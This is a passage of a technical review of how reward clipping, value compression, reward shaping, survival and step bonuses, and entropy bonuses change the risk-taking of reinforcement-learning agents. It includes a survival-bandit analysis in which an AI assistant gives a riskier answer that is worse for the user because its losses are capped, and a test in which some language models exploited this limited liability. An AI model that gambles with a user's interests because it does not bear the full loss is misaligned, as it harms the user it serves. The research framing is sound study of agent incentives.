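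Schaul and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and divide the prediction errors by a single number computed from the spread of the rewards and the size of the returns. This changes how quickly an estimate moves but not where it settles, because positive and negative errors are divided by the same number. The estimate for the long shot still settles at its true mean of 2.

### Compressing the return

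Pohlen and colleagues wanted to keep the unclipped rewards and still have small learning targets, so they compressed the values that the network learns. Their compression function is

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

with ε = 0.01. It turns 20 into about 3.8 and −99 into about −10. The small εx term keeps the inverse function, h⁻¹, from becoming ever steeper as values grow.

Many agents learn with a Bellman update, which sets the value of an action to the average of its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Pohlen and colleagues' version is

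Q(s, a) ← E[h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))]

where Q is the compressed value and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent looks up the compressed values of the next actions, restores the best one to its original scale, discounts it and adds the reward. It then compresses the total and averages over everything that might happen.

The order of the last two operations determines the agent's attitude to risk. Write q for the restored value, h⁻¹(Q). When the updates settle,

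q(s, a) = h⁻¹(E[h(r + γ max q(s′, a′))])

If the environment is deterministic, there is nothing to average, so h⁻¹ cancels h. This leaves the ordinary Bellman equation, and Pohlen and colleagues prove that the agent learns the true values. If the outcome is random, the averaging comes between h and h⁻¹, so they no longer cancel. The right-hand side is then the certainty equivalent of a gamble under the utility function h.

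With ε = 0, the hazard works out as follows:

E[h(X)] = 0.99 × (√2 − 1) − 0.01 × (√100 − 1) ≈ 0.320

q = (1 + 0.320)² − 1 ≈ 0.74

The long shot's value is (1 + 0.1 × (√21 − 1))² − 1 ≈ 0.84. With Pohlen and colleagues' ε of 0.01, the values are 0.72 and 0.88, so the extra term has little effect at this scale. The table compares these certainty equivalents with those under clipping and under the symmetric logarithm, or symlog, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), a stronger compression that several newer agents use.

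| Action | Neutral | Clipped reward | Square root (ε = 0) | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hazard | 0 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Long shot | 2 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The square-root agent still picks the long shot, but it prefers the hazard to safe. The symlog agent completely reverses the neutral agent's ranking, as clipping does. Unlike clipping, though, compression leaves the agent some sensitivity to the size of gains and losses. A neutral agent prefers safe to the hazard once the 1% loss exceeds 49, the square-root agent once it exceeds about 381, and the symlog agent only once it exceeds a trillion.

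These figures assume that the network learns the exact average of its compressed targets. Pohlen and colleagues trained with the Huber loss, which can clip the effect of large errors even after compression. This would raise the figure for the hazard to about 0.97 and lower the one for the long shot to about 0.23.

Unlike clipping, compression applies to everything the agent still expects to receive, so its effect depends on future rewards. Suppose a guaranteed reward of 100 follows whichever action the agent takes, with no discounting. The square-root agent now values the long shot at 1.92, safe at 0.5 and the hazard at −0.75, ranking them in the same order as a risk-neutral agent. The hazard's bad outcome now reduces the total from about 100 to 1, and the compression function is concave over that range. The same agent could refuse the hazard early in a high-reward episode and accept it near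 the end.

### Certainty equivalents inside certainty equivalents

Each q on the right-hand side of the equation is itself a certainty equivalent. Writing C(X) for h⁻¹(E[h(X)]), the value of a fixed plan is

C(r₀ + γC(r₁ + γC(r₂ + …)))

Compression is therefore a nested risk measure, although it wasn't chosen for that purpose. Without discounting, two long shots in a row have a nested value of 1.86 and a static value of 1.89, while their true mean is 4. The nested and static values are close here, but *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) proves that applying a risk measure at every step does not in general find the policy that optimizes that measure for the whole return.

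Fatemi and Tavakoli derive the same nested equation for a broad class of compression functions. A concave function makes the learned value too low and a convex one makes it too high. The size of the error depends on the action, so the agent can also rank actions incorrectly.

In random environments, the updates might also fail to settle. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the updates settle if γ is less than 1/(L·L′), where L and L′ are the steepest slopes of h and its inverse. These slopes are 0.51 and 100, so the proof covers only discount factors below about 0.02, whereas they trained with 0.999. They acknowledge this gap, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their agent learned stably, and it did much worse on the games they tested when they removed the compression.

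Atari games are mostly deterministic, which may explain why the distortion did little harm there. But a network that can't distinguish two situations averages over them as if one were picked at random, so even a deterministic game can be effectively random for it.

### Compression without the distortion

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) avoid this distortion in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* by splitting each update into two steps. The agent first moves its estimate a small fraction of the way towards the new target in the original units. It then compresses the result and moves the stored value towards it. The stored value and the compressed result are always close together, so the compression curve is nearly straight between them. If the fraction shrinks to zero during training, the estimates converge to the true values.

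Even a fixed fraction can restore the risk-neutral order. With a fraction of 0.1, which van Seijen and colleagues used in their Atari tests, the square-root agent would value the long shot at about 1.74 and the hazard at about 0.41.

Dann and Thangarajah instead split each reward into components between −1 and +1, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. A loss of 99 sets the first six components to −1 and the seventh to about −0.56. The agent learns a separate value for each component and adds them up using the weights, which keeps every learning target small without discarding the reward's size. They prove that, with a table of values instead of a neural network, this method behaves exactly like ordinary learning from unclipped rewards if there are enough components to represent the largest reward.

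### Non-linear Bellman equations

Clipping and compression both belong to a larger family that van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) set out in *General non-linear Bellman equations*. The ordinary equation averages r + γv, where v is the value of the next state. They replace this sum with any function f(r, v):

v(s) = E[f(r, v(s′))]

Transforming only the reward gives g(r) + γv, and clipping is one choice of g. Transforming only the next value gives r + g(v), which makes discounting depend on the size of the value. Pohlen and colleagues transform the whole target, which gives h(r + γh⁻¹(v)).

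Their main example of a transformed value is power discounting, which replaces γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive values and the mirror image for negative ones. This shrinks large values proportionally more than small ones. They compare an action that leads to a state worth 1 with an action that leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. The gamble is worth twice as much on average for any p, so an agent with ordinary discounting always takes it. With power discounting at γ = 0.5, the agent takes the sure option whenever p is below about 0.15. Changing only the discounting can therefore make an agent risk-averse about gains.

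Transforming rewards can also exaggerate large gains. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that an exponential function of the reward, combined with ordinary discounting, can reproduce the choices of a hyperbolic discounter when each episode has a single reward at the end, but they note that the match fails for random rewards. The function is convex, so it favours gambles with a small chance of a large reward. To imitate a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 using γ = 0.99 and a reference reward of 1, the agent would have to value an immediate gamble of this kind at about 8.5, more than four times its mean.

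### Which agents still compress

According to Dann and Thangarajah, compression became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. *Agent57* (2020) uses Pohlen and colleagues' function, and so does MuZero, the planning agent DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero's network gives a probability to each whole number from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale. The agent averages these numbers, weighted by probability, and then undoes the compression. In the Atari version, with ε = 0.001, an accurate network would therefore value the long shot at about 0.84. With the same probabilities, undoing the compression before averaging would give about 2.02, almost the true mean.

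DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns by imagining the results of its actions, averages in this safer order. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses symlog with squared error for some of the network's inputs but not for rewards and returns, which may be random. For these, the network assigns probabilities to a set of values, spaced closely near zero and increasingly widely further out, and the agent averages the values in their original units. When the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns is more than 1, the agent also divides returns by that distance. This rescales returns without clipping them, so a disaster with a 1% chance keeps its full size relative to other returns.

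Among newer agents, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) predicts rewards and values as probability distributions over a logarithmic scale, and *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) does much the same with symlog. *Horizon Imagination* (February 2026) instead trains its value network to predict the symlog of the return by squared error, then inverts the prediction. The table's last column shows the result of this calculation, 0.90 for the hazard and 0.36 for the long shot. This distorts only the part of the return that the value network estimates, because the rewards on the imagined steps are added in their original units.

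Dreamer 4 estimates rewards and values in the same way as DreamerV3 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). But its policy update uses only whether each outcome was better or worse than the predicted value, not by how much. This is meant to give equal weight to tasks with different reward scales.

In the three-action example, an agent that at first chooses each action equally often has an expected reward of 0.83. The hazard gives more than this 99% of the time, the long shot 10% of the time and the safe action never. About 91% of the better-than-expected outcomes therefore come from the hazard, so the first update makes the agent more likely to choose it, even if its value estimates are correct. Dreamer 4 also has a term that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in its training data, which would limit the shift if that behaviour was cautious.

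## Theory: how bonuses, penalties and early endings change risk-taking

Clipping and compression change the size of rewards a task already gives. Engineers also add new rewards and decide which events end an episode early. Both choices affect how an agent treats danger, because they determine what it loses or gains when an episode stops.

### Shaping with potentials

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as when a robot reaches its destination, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never get there. Reward shaping adds rewards for signs of progress, but the agent may learn to collect these instead of doing the task. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the hypothetical example of a soccer agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and so touches it repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a real case from 1998, in which an agent that was supposed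 to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in small circles, collecting the reward for approaching the goal without reaching it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

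F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless task, the last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

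Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar invariance result in 1975.

### Why the result extends to risk

The cancellation happens in every single episode and not only on average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping corresponds exactly to adding a constant to the return. For episodes from one starting state, the whole distribution of returns therefore moves by c = −Φ(s₀) without changing shape:

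Var(G + c) = Var(G)

CVaR_α(G + c) = CVaR_α(G) + c

Entropic risk(G + c) = Entropic risk(G) + c

The third line holds because the factor exp(−βc) comes out of the expectation. Shaping therefore does not change the order of policies ranked by variance, static CVaR or entropic risk.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an agent that maximises static CVaR may need to remember how much it has earned so far. Shaping changes this running total by γ^t Φ(s_t) − Φ(s₀) at step t. The agent can still follow the best policy if it knows the potentials and the time step, because it can then subtract this change.

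*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also uses shaping, for an agent that maximises a reward while keeping separate safety costs within bounds. Potential shaping of the reward leaves the best permitted policy unchanged. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the sparse rewards that CVaR can create. The classical method adds a continuous variable to the state but can leave the agent with little feedback until late in the episode. The new version gives a reward at every step.

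### Five ways to lose the guarantee

A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can change even a risk-neutral agent's choice. In an example from *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017), one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 109.9 and 990, so the agent chooses the ending with no reward. If a designer bases a car's potential on how close it is to its destination, the same mistake could reward the car for crashing just short of it, where the potential is still high. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

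A mismatched discount factor has a less obvious effect. Suppose the designer leaves γ out of the shaping reward, but the agent learns with γ = 0.99. The reward then splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary potential shaping. The remainder adds 1% of the next state's potential to the reward at every step, so an agent moving among states with a potential of 100 receives a bonus of 1 per step.

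Reward shaping can mislead a risk-averse agent when starting states are random. Suppose half of all episodes start at A and earn about 0, and the other half start at B and earn about 5. An agent that maximises the CVaR of the worst 50% should concentrate on the episodes from A. If A has a potential of −10 and B has a potential of 0, the shaped returns are about 10 and 5, so the agent concentrates on B instead. Giving all starting states the same potential prevents this.

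Clipping after shaping also breaks the result. Suppose each of the three actions ends the episode and the starting state has a potential of −1, so that shaping adds 1 to every reward. After clipping, safe and long shot both average 1 and hazard averages 0.98. Clipping without shaping gave 0.5 for safe, 0.1 for long shot and 0.98 for hazard, so adding 1 to every reward before clipping moves hazard from first place to last.

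The last problem arises when a utility function's risk aversion depends on wealth. For example, the square-root agent turned down the $2 million coin flip in favor of a sure $900,000. If shaping adds $10 million to every outcome, the agent takes the flip, because it now values the flip at about $977,000 above the added sum. Value compression based on a square root has the same weakness. Entropic risk avoids this problem because an exponential utility function gives the same choices at every level of wealth.

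### Bonuses for staying and penalties for waiting

Many added rewards are not potential-based. A common one is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the episode continues. With γ = 0.99, the agent's horizon is 100 steps, so a bonus of 1 per step is worth 100, and a 1% chance of ending the episode lowers the agent's expected return by about 1. With γ = 0.999, the same chance lowers it by about 10. A survival bonus can therefore work like an explicit penalty for disaster, because the agent loses all future bonuses when the episode ends.

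The bonus makes the agent cautious only about ending the episode. It has no effect on a gamble that could lose the designer a lot of money but lets the episode continue. It can also discourage the agent from finishing its task. If finishing earns 50 and ends the episode, while idling earns a total of 100, the agent does better by idling.

Designers use a step penalty to encourage speed, but it can also give an agent a reason to end the episode early. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for continuing for ever total 100, so an agent that cannot finish the task prefers an immediate ending with a penalty of 50. Even an agent that could finish may prefer to crash. If completing the task brings no other reward and takes at least 69 steps, the discounted step penalties add up to more than 50. The agent appears reckless, but it is minimising its expected penalties.

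In the closest documented cases, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*) trained agents to cross small grids to a goal, with 10 runs per condition. In one task, the agent had to find a gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward.

One set of agents received a bonus for each step that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. An agent could earn a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever, roughly as much as by reaching the goal. No agent learned to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs across two tasks, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every episode. In the lava task, these agents died in 7.7% of early training episodes, compared with 22.5% for agents with no added reward. This is consistent with the effect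 of a survival bonus, although agents that go in loops also approach the lava less often.

Another set of agents received proper potential shaping based on the same straight-line distance, scaled so that the start had a potential of −1. All living states had negative potentials, while lava and the goal both had a potential of zero, so stepping into lava earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. Dying was never the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total in every episode that ends and only the goal gives the task reward. But early in training the agents died in 53.3% of episodes, more than twice the rate without shaping.

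*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain this. It shows that, for learners that store values in a table, potential shaping leads to the same updates as using the potentials as initial value estimates. The agent here therefore learns as if it had started with estimates of −0.5 for being alive and 0 for lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used neural networks, for which the equivalence is only approximate. The choice of potential also matters. With a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles, the early death rate rose only to 28.9%, and the agent learned the task faster than it did without shaping.

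Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether a per-step bonus could explain why some runs failed. In a grid without lava, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrower view never learned. The negative potentials gave a small bonus on every step, which cancels in the discounted return but not in the undiscounted return. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted return than successful ones, about 2.5 to 2.8 compared with 2.1. But when they raised the potentials to turn the bonus into a penalty, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the bonus cannot be the whole explanation.

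### Limited liability

An ending can also protect an agent from losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a survival bandit. A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among gambles. In the survival version, each reward changes a budget b, and the game stops when the budget reaches zero or after a set number of rounds. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so a reward R counts as max(−b, R). If someone else bears the rest of the loss, the agent's return does not include it.

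The agent's expected return from round t onward has two parts:

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′), summed over budgets b′ above zero

The first, the limited-liability term, favours gambles because it counts gains in full but caps losses at the budget. The second, the survival term, favours caution because an agent that goes bankrupt earns nothing in later rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. The user may be satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100), and leaves when the budget runs out.

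| Assistant's choice | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 | Chance of losing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for sure | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

With a budget of 10, the assistant can lose only 10 from either bad result. The average is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for the extreme one. If one round is left, the assistant gives the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user. By the same calculation, it makes this choice for every budget below 50.

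The more rounds remain, the more reward the assistant forfeits by losing the user. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that the assistant stops giving the extreme answer at low budgets somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. Rough arithmetic gives a similar range. An assistant with a budget of 10 can ask for more detail 11 times, which raises the budget to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied response. This earns about 6 less per round than the moderate answer, or 66 less in total. A single extreme answer loses 5% of future reward in expectation, which is about 35 if 100 rounds remain and about 70 if 200 remain.

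### When caution or gambling wins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions for each kind of behaviour. An agent whose budget could cover the worst loss in every remaining round picks the action with the highest average reward. The budget needed for this falls as the end approaches.

At low budgets, the agent picks the action most likely to survive the next round if its advantage in survival probability over every other action is at least

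(ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max

where ε is the most immediate reward the agent could give up by choosing it, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of the future if it survives. For example, if the future is worth between 950 and 1,000 and the agent gives up at most 5, an advantage of 5.5 percentage points is enough. In a long game, v_max tends to grow faster than the gap between v_max and v_min, so even a tiny advantage can be decisive.

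A second theorem covers survival to the end of the game. The safest action is the best choice if its advantage in survival probability is at least the reward gap divided by the current budget. The reward gap is the difference between what two actions earn when the agent survives, weighted by how likely survival is.

The condition for gambling uses an optimistic average that counts every bad outcome as zero. At a small budget, the agent picks the action with the highest optimistic average if its lead is large enough to outweigh the budget at stake and any loss of future value. In the last round there is no future value, so a lead at least as large as the budget is enough. The extreme answer has an optimistic average of 9.5 and the moderate one has 9, so the theorem guarantees gambling only up to a budget of 0.5. The direct calculation showed gambling up to 50, so the theorem can greatly understate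 the range of budgets at which an agent will gamble. All these results assume that the agent knows the odds and plans perfectly.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their labels differ from standard ones. They call a choice risk-neutral if it has the highest average reward before losses are cut off, risk-averse if it has the highest chance of survival, and risk-seeking if it has the highest optimistic average. One choice can fit several labels. Long shot has both the highest average and the highest optimistic average of the three actions, so choosing it is both risk-neutral and risk-seeking. Under the standard definition, the agent in a survival bandit is always risk-neutral about its own return. It has a risk attitude only toward the designer's outcome, which includes losses the agent never bears.

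They also gave five language models a small version of the problem. Each model had $1 and chose between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal odds. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds and debts ignored, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. The three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when told to take their time and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver.

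Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also left unclear whether a bankrupt player still owes the rest of a loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed no debt in its three-round calculation but subtracted the full $10 in its ten-round one. The test shows that some models can find and use limited liability, but it provides little evidence of how often they would.

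### Removing the incentive

Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome does not work in this setting. With a budget of 10, changing the "very dissatisfied" reward from −100 to −1,000 has no effect, because the agent loses 10 either way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative action instead. They prove that a designer who can adjust rewards by outcome and budget can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that causes it.

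Asking for more detail meets this condition because it always leads to a neutral response. With one round left and a budget of 10, adding more than 8 to the neutral reward makes asking the best choice. But this makes the assistant overcautious, when the moderate answer is best for the user. The moderate and extreme answers both produce satisfied users, so raising the reward for a satisfied user would help the extreme answer more. The only outcome unique to the moderate answer is a dissatisfied user, which a designer would hardly want to reward.

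A designer who controls the training environment can take the simpler option of recording the full loss on the final step. The last-round averages then return to 1, 7 and 4.5, and the agent gives the moderate answer. This removes the limited-liability term's bias but leaves the survival term in place.

The other proposal is to lengthen the horizon when people care about a longer future than the agent does. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed for a safer action to become the better choice is roughly proportional to the value of the future divided by that action's survival advantage. A small advantage may therefore require a very long horizon. Lengthening it too far brings back the opposite problem, because an agent with a low budget and a long future gives up a lot of reward to survive.

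## Theory: what an entropy bonus does to risk-taking

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, whereas a survival bonus rewards it for what happens in the environment. The aim is to keep the agent trying actions it might otherwise drop too early. An entropy bonus changes how often the agent takes dangerous actions, but not how it values a gamble.

### Soft values

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

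H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

This is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum of ln n if all n actions are equally likely. Writing Q(a) for the value of action a, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π)

where the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. At the best policy, Q(a) − α ln π(a) must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. Calling this common value V gives

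π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so

V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

V also equals the expected reward plus the bonus under this policy, and researchers call it the soft value. In the three-action example, the values are 0.5 for safe, 0 for hazard and 2 for long shot. At α = 1, the agent picks long shot 74% of the time, safe 16% and hazard 10%. Its expected reward is 1.55 and its bonus is 0.75, so its soft value is 2.31.

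The soft value is never below the best action's value and never exceeds it by more than α ln n, a standard bound that *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) restates. The excess is larger in states with many good actions. At α = 1, a state with three actions worth 1 each has a soft value of 2.10, so the agent prefers it to a state with a single action worth 2.

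### Chance and choice

The bonus applies only to the agent's own randomness. A soft agent averages over the environment's randomness in the ordinary way:

Q(s, a) = r + γE[V(s′)]

The agent is therefore risk-neutral about chance. It would still choose the hazardous action 10% of the time if a sure reward of 0 replaced the hazard. But with the hazard in place, its random choices lead to the −99 about once per 1,000 decisions.

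*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) defends this different treatment of chance and choice. Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, with no bonus. Pitis applies that rule only to the environment's lotteries and treats the bonus as an option premium, the extra value of choosing an action rather than having it imposed. From further axioms about choice, Pitis derives the soft value and the soft policy as the only consistent combination.

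Under one of these axioms, improving an option can never lower the value of a choice, which implies that adding an option can't lower it either. A designer might object because an extra option can reduce the average reward. With only safe and long shot available, the agent's soft value at α = 1 is 2.20 and its average reward is 1.73. Adding the hazard raises the soft value to 2.31 but lowers the average reward to 1.55. The option premium makes sense if the agent can avoid bad actions, but this agent will sometimes take them.

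Another axiom is that the relative odds of two actions should not depend on what other actions are available. Pitis warns that this axiom fails for similar or redundant actions. If ten buttons all triggered the hazard, the agent would trigger it 53% of the time.

### When inference assumes good luck

Entropy bonuses also have a derivation from probability theory, and here a real appetite for risk can enter. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the control-as-inference model, which adds an imaginary event to every step: that the step was "optimal". The probability of this event is proportional to exp(r). The model then asks what the agent probably did, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, a whole sequence of states and actions τ has probability

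P(τ | optimal) ∝ P(τ) × exp(total reward)

In a deterministic environment, the answer is the soft policy with α = 1. In a random one, exact inference gives a different rule for valuing actions:

Q(s, a) = r + ln E[exp(V(s′))]

The second term is the certainty equivalent under entropic risk with β = −1, so the agent is risk-seeking. If each payoff in the three-action example is the value of the next state, the agent again values the hazard at about 0.99 and the safe action at 0.5. When these are the only two actions, an exact-inference agent picks the hazard 62% of the time, and a soft agent picks it 38% of the time. Increasing the possible loss from 99 to a million would not change the 62% figure.

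This happens because assuming success changes the odds of good luck as well as the odds of good actions. Almost none of the "optimal" histories include the −99. As Levine explains, the agent acts as if it could influence the environment, at a penalty for departing from the true odds. A risk-averse agent, by contrast, acts as if an imaginary opponent could shift the odds against it. Making the hazard's 99% chance of +1 certain incurs a penalty of only about 0.01, leaving 0.99. Making the long shot's 10% chance of winning certain incurs a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3, leaving 17.7.

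Levine warns that such policies can lead to "disastrously bad outcomes" and corrects the method by holding the environment's probabilities fixed. The corrected method considers only distributions of the form

q(τ) = P(s₁) × Π P(s′ | s, a)π(a | s)

and looks for the policy that brings q closest to the exact answer. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The environment's probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel:

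−KL(q ‖ P(τ | optimal)) = E_q[Σ (r − ln π(a | s))] + constant

The sum is the expected reward plus the entropy, and maximising it brings back the risk-neutral rule r + E[V(s′)]. Statisticians call this kind of restricted search variational inference. They normally use it because exact inference is too hard, but here it also gives a more sensible agent.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as risk-seeking when the environment is random, but this refers to the exact-inference version. The paper also recommends the variational version instead. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, follows the risk-neutral rule.

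### Temperature and reward scale

The soft policy depends only on Q/α, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on it as dividing the temperature by 10. Levine points out that a designer can always absorb the temperature into the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fixes the temperature at 1 because an observer can't separate it from the scale of the rewards using choices alone. For example, someone who sees an agent take the hazard 10% of the time can't tell whether its temperature is high or its rewards are small.

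The table gives the probability that a soft agent picks the hazard from the three actions.

| Rewards used in training | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | about 2 in a billion |
| Divided by 10 | 31% | 10% |
| Clipped to between −1 and +1 | 49% | 99% |

Dividing rewards by a constant greater than 1 makes an agent with an entropy bonus more random, though it is harmless for an ordinary risk-neutral agent. A designer who rescales rewards for stability therefore has to rescale α as well. Many implementations avoid the problem by adjusting α automatically to hold the entropy at a target.

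Lowering the temperature helps only if the training reward ranks the actions correctly. Pitis notes that an agent's expected return never falls as the temperature falls, but that return is calculated from the training reward. The clipped reward ranks the hazard highest, so a lower temperature makes the agent choose it more consistently.

Under exact inference, the temperature also controls the agent's optimism, because β equals −1/α. At α = 0.1, an exact-inference agent choosing between safe and hazard picks the hazard 99.3% of the time, while a soft agent picks it 0.7% of the time. An engineer who lowered the temperature to make an exact-inference agent more careful would make it less careful.

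### Why a random agent keeps its distance

An entropy bonus can also make an agent avoid dangerous places. Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors, each ten steps long. At every step in the narrow corridor, one of three moves is safe, and the other two carry a penalty of 99 and end the episode. In the wide corridor, all three moves are safe, but entering carries a penalty of 5. Rewards are not discounted.

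In the narrow corridor, the agent at α = 1 takes the safe move almost every time, so it earns almost no bonus. In the wide corridor, it can move at random and earn a bonus of ln 3 per step, or about 11 in total. This is more than the 5 in reward it gives up, so it takes the wide corridor, as it would at any temperature above about 0.46. At α = 0.1, the bonus is worth only 1.1, so the agent takes the narrow corridor.

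This caution arises because the narrow corridor leaves few good options, so raising the loss from 99 to 99,000 would hardly change the agent's choice. The size of the loss matters much more if the agent cannot control its randomness. If it makes one move in ten at random, it has about a 50% chance of a fatal move in the narrow corridor, and the expected penalty grows with the loss. Cliff walking, a standard grid-world test, depends on this second kind of caution.

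In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained an agent with an entropy bonus to cross a two-dimensional space where some regions near the start carried a penalty. The agent moved past these regions with little randomness and more randomly afterwards. When they added a new obstacle to the later part of the route, this agent often found a way around it, while an agent trained without the bonus always hit it. Adding random noise to the second agent's actions could get it past the obstacle, but also sent it into the penalized regions.

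When an episode can end early, the entropy bonus also works like a survival bonus, making the agent reluctant to finish the task. With three equally good actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted future bonuses total about 110. Subtracting α ln n from the bonus at every step, where n is the number of actions, removes the incentive to stay, but acts as a step penalty whenever the agent's choices are less than fully random.

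### Protection against changed rewards

Random policies can also protect an agent against errors in its reward function. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that an agent with an entropy bonus behaves as if an opponent could alter its rewards after seeing its policy. They measure entropy relative to a uniform policy u, which chooses all n actions equally often. For a single choice, their result is

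max over π of [Σ π(a)Q(a) − α KL(π ‖ u)] = max over π, min over Δ of Σ π(a)(Q(a) − Δ(a))

Here Δ(a) is the amount that the opponent takes away from action a, subject to the limit

(1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

The exponential weights large cuts heavily, so the opponent has to offset a cut to one action with increases to others. Against the soft policy, the worst change in the three-action example at α = 1 lowers the reward of the long shot by 0.79 and raises the rewards of safe by 0.71 and the hazard by 1.21. All three actions are then worth 1.21, so the agent has no reason to change its policy.

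The soft policy averages at least 1.21 under any permitted change to the rewards. An agent that always picks the long shot could average as little as 0.90, because the opponent could lower its average by up to ln 3, or about 1.10. Under the original rewards, though, the soft policy averages less than that agent, 1.55 instead of 2.

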